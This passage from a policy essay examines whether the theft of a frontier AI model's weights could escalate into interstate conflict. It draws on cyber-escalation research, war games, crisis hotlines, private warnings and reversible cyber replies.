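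Healey and Jervis (2020) argue that the effect of hacking depends on the setting. In calm times, it can relieve pressure by giving leaders a way to respond without killing anyone. In an acute crisis, it may encourage leaders to strike early, before they lose the chance. The evidence of restraint is therefore fairly good for a theft discovered in calm times, but much weaker for one discovered during a naval standoff.

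### Why a stolen model might be different

A government might care far more about a frontier model than about the secrets it has lost before. There is a little evidence that beliefs about AI affect how aggressively people respond. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a RAND exercise about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Players who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive American response and were willing to bypass the government's usual procedures. Leal and Musgrave (2023) found that Americans generally favoured answering cyberattacks in kind, but became more willing to escalate as deaths and economic damage increased. Neither study shows that people would respond to the loss of a technological lead as they would to the loss of lives.

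The victim may also believe that it has little time. If a thief could soon use the model to build a much better one, the victim might think that waiting a month for proof would mean losing the chance to act. This concern rests mostly on argument. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a series of strategic interactions. The first is a game played only once, in which both sides sabotage each other although cooperation would bring the most economic growth. That first result depends heavily on the two sides meeting only once. States that expect to deal with each other for decades have a reason for restraint, which disappears if both think the next few months will decide everything.

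AI that hacks quickly could weaken two of the restraints Borghard and Lonergan describe. If an agent can find a way into a network in days, a government is more likely to have a cyber reply ready, and it loses less by giving up its existing access. The Hugging Face incident showed that an AI agent can carry out a complex intrusion over a weekend, but not that faster hacking makes leaders more likely to escalate.

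In *Red Kraken*, a July 2026 CSIS exercise with members of two congressional committees, an AI agent played Beijing. The agent attacked American ports and, when the players defended the main transport hubs, attacked ports again along with logistics software. It aimed more at delay than at permanent damage, while leaders tried to work out whether they faced a signal, preparation for war or the start of an attack. An AI-run theft could cause similar confusion, especially if nobody knew whether a government had ordered it.

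The best-supported concern is that a model may have close ties to military systems. SIPRI (2026), a peace research institute in Stockholm, expects conventional and nuclear forces to become more entangled, and points to Ukraine's 2025 drone attack on Russian bomber bases. Lonergan and Lonergan doubt that hacking usually escalates, because secrecy normally gives leaders time to calm down, but they argue in *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023) that intrusions near nuclear command systems could cause unintended escalation.

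*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes a war game with 580 players that tested how the ability to hack nuclear command systems affects decisions in a crisis. Fear that a rival could hack their systems gave players no immediate incentive to use nuclear weapons first. Overconfidence in their own ability to hack the rival was more dangerous, because it encouraged them to attack its nuclear forces. Players who felt vulnerable also tended to delegate launch authority in advance or automate launches. By analogy, a state that thinks a stolen model has given it excellent hacking tools may be more dangerous than the state that lost the model.

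### What players did when they had to reply

Recent war games show how hard it is to choose a limited reply. *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* (Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri, 2025) describes three CSIS games about a deadly cyberattack on the United States. Players wanted to help people at home and retaliate just enough to deter another attack, but they struggled to agree on how much was enough. One player, quoted in Harding's testimony, favoured a proportional response "as soon as we figure out what a proportional response is". Another objected that the public would never know about a covert cyber reply, and wanted something people could see.

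Proportionality would be even harder to judge after a model theft, because there would be no destroyed buildings or deaths to compare with the reply. A visible reply might satisfy voters, but it would also make backing down harder for the leaders of the state that stole the model.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on a different RAND exercise, which ran a scenario called Robot Insurgency four times. Players recommended incompatible replies depending on whom they blamed. A government that acted before establishing who had stolen a model could therefore choose the wrong kind of reply as well as the wrong target.

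These suggest that officials would improvise their response to the theft of a model's weights. But they did not test what leaders do after such a theft, so they provide little evidence of how often one would lead to war.

### Hotlines, warnings and limits

Governments have several ways to reduce the danger, but there is not much evidence that any of them has prevented an escalation.

A hotline lets leaders ask what an intruder is doing before they act. The 2015 agreement between the United States and China set one up for cybercrime, but in 2020 Buchanan and Cunningham found that the two countries had no crisis channel specifically for cyber operations. Even when a hotline exists, the other side may not answer. China declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon in February 2023.

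The record with Russia is slightly better. Obama warned Putin in person in September 2016, and a month later the Obama administration sent Moscow another warning through a channel created for cyber incidents. Nobody knows whether either warning stopped anything Russia had planned.

A private warning can also show how a rival sees the dispute. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Chinese officials had made ambiguous remarks about the hacking of American infrastructure at a meeting in Geneva in December 2024. The Americans present took the remarks as a tacit admission and a warning over Taiwan. The exchange helped Washington understand the threat but did not remove it.

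Evidence from games gives states some reason to try warnings more often. *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) studied 394 games with 1,090 players. Players chose an action, then heard any threats from others and could change their minds. Threats stopped planned cyber operations about as often as planned physical attacks, but players threatened much less often in response to cyber operations. The result concerns attacks, and spies who expect to go unnoticed may be harder to deter.

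States can also agree to leave some targets alone. In 2015 a UN group that included Russia, China and the United States agreed that states should not damage each other's critical infrastructure in peacetime. That December, hackers cut power in Ukraine, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. States might be more likely to keep a promise not to enter nuclear command networks, because every nuclear power has a strong interest in keeping it. But it would be hard to verify, and would help with model theft only if thieves also kept stolen models off those networks.

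Harding proposes that officials assume any cyberattack on critical infrastructure has a destructive intent. This policy might deter some attackers, but if officials applied it to every intrusion at an AI developer, they would treat theft as sabotage and be more likely to start a conflict.

Reversible replies, such as shutting down a network for a few days, leave something to restore if the victim has made a mistake. The most cited example of a limited cyber reply is from June 2019. After Iran shot down an American drone, the United States responded with a cyber operation instead of airstrikes, according to the Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber escalation* (2019). Fighting did not follow immediately, but in January 2020 the United States killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani, and Iran fired missiles at bases housing American troops. The cyber operation therefore at most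 delayed the fighting.

According to a critique from the Institute for Defense Analyses, claims that cyber operations can calm a crisis go beyond what the underlying studies tested. The Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know about Cyber Operations During Militarized Crises?* (2022) raises similar doubts. The target of a shutdown also cannot tell that it is temporary. If the victim of a model theft disables the thief's cluster, it should privately tell the thief's government what it has done, why, and when the computers will work again. This would give up some secrecy but make that government less likely to mistake the shutdown for the start of a war.
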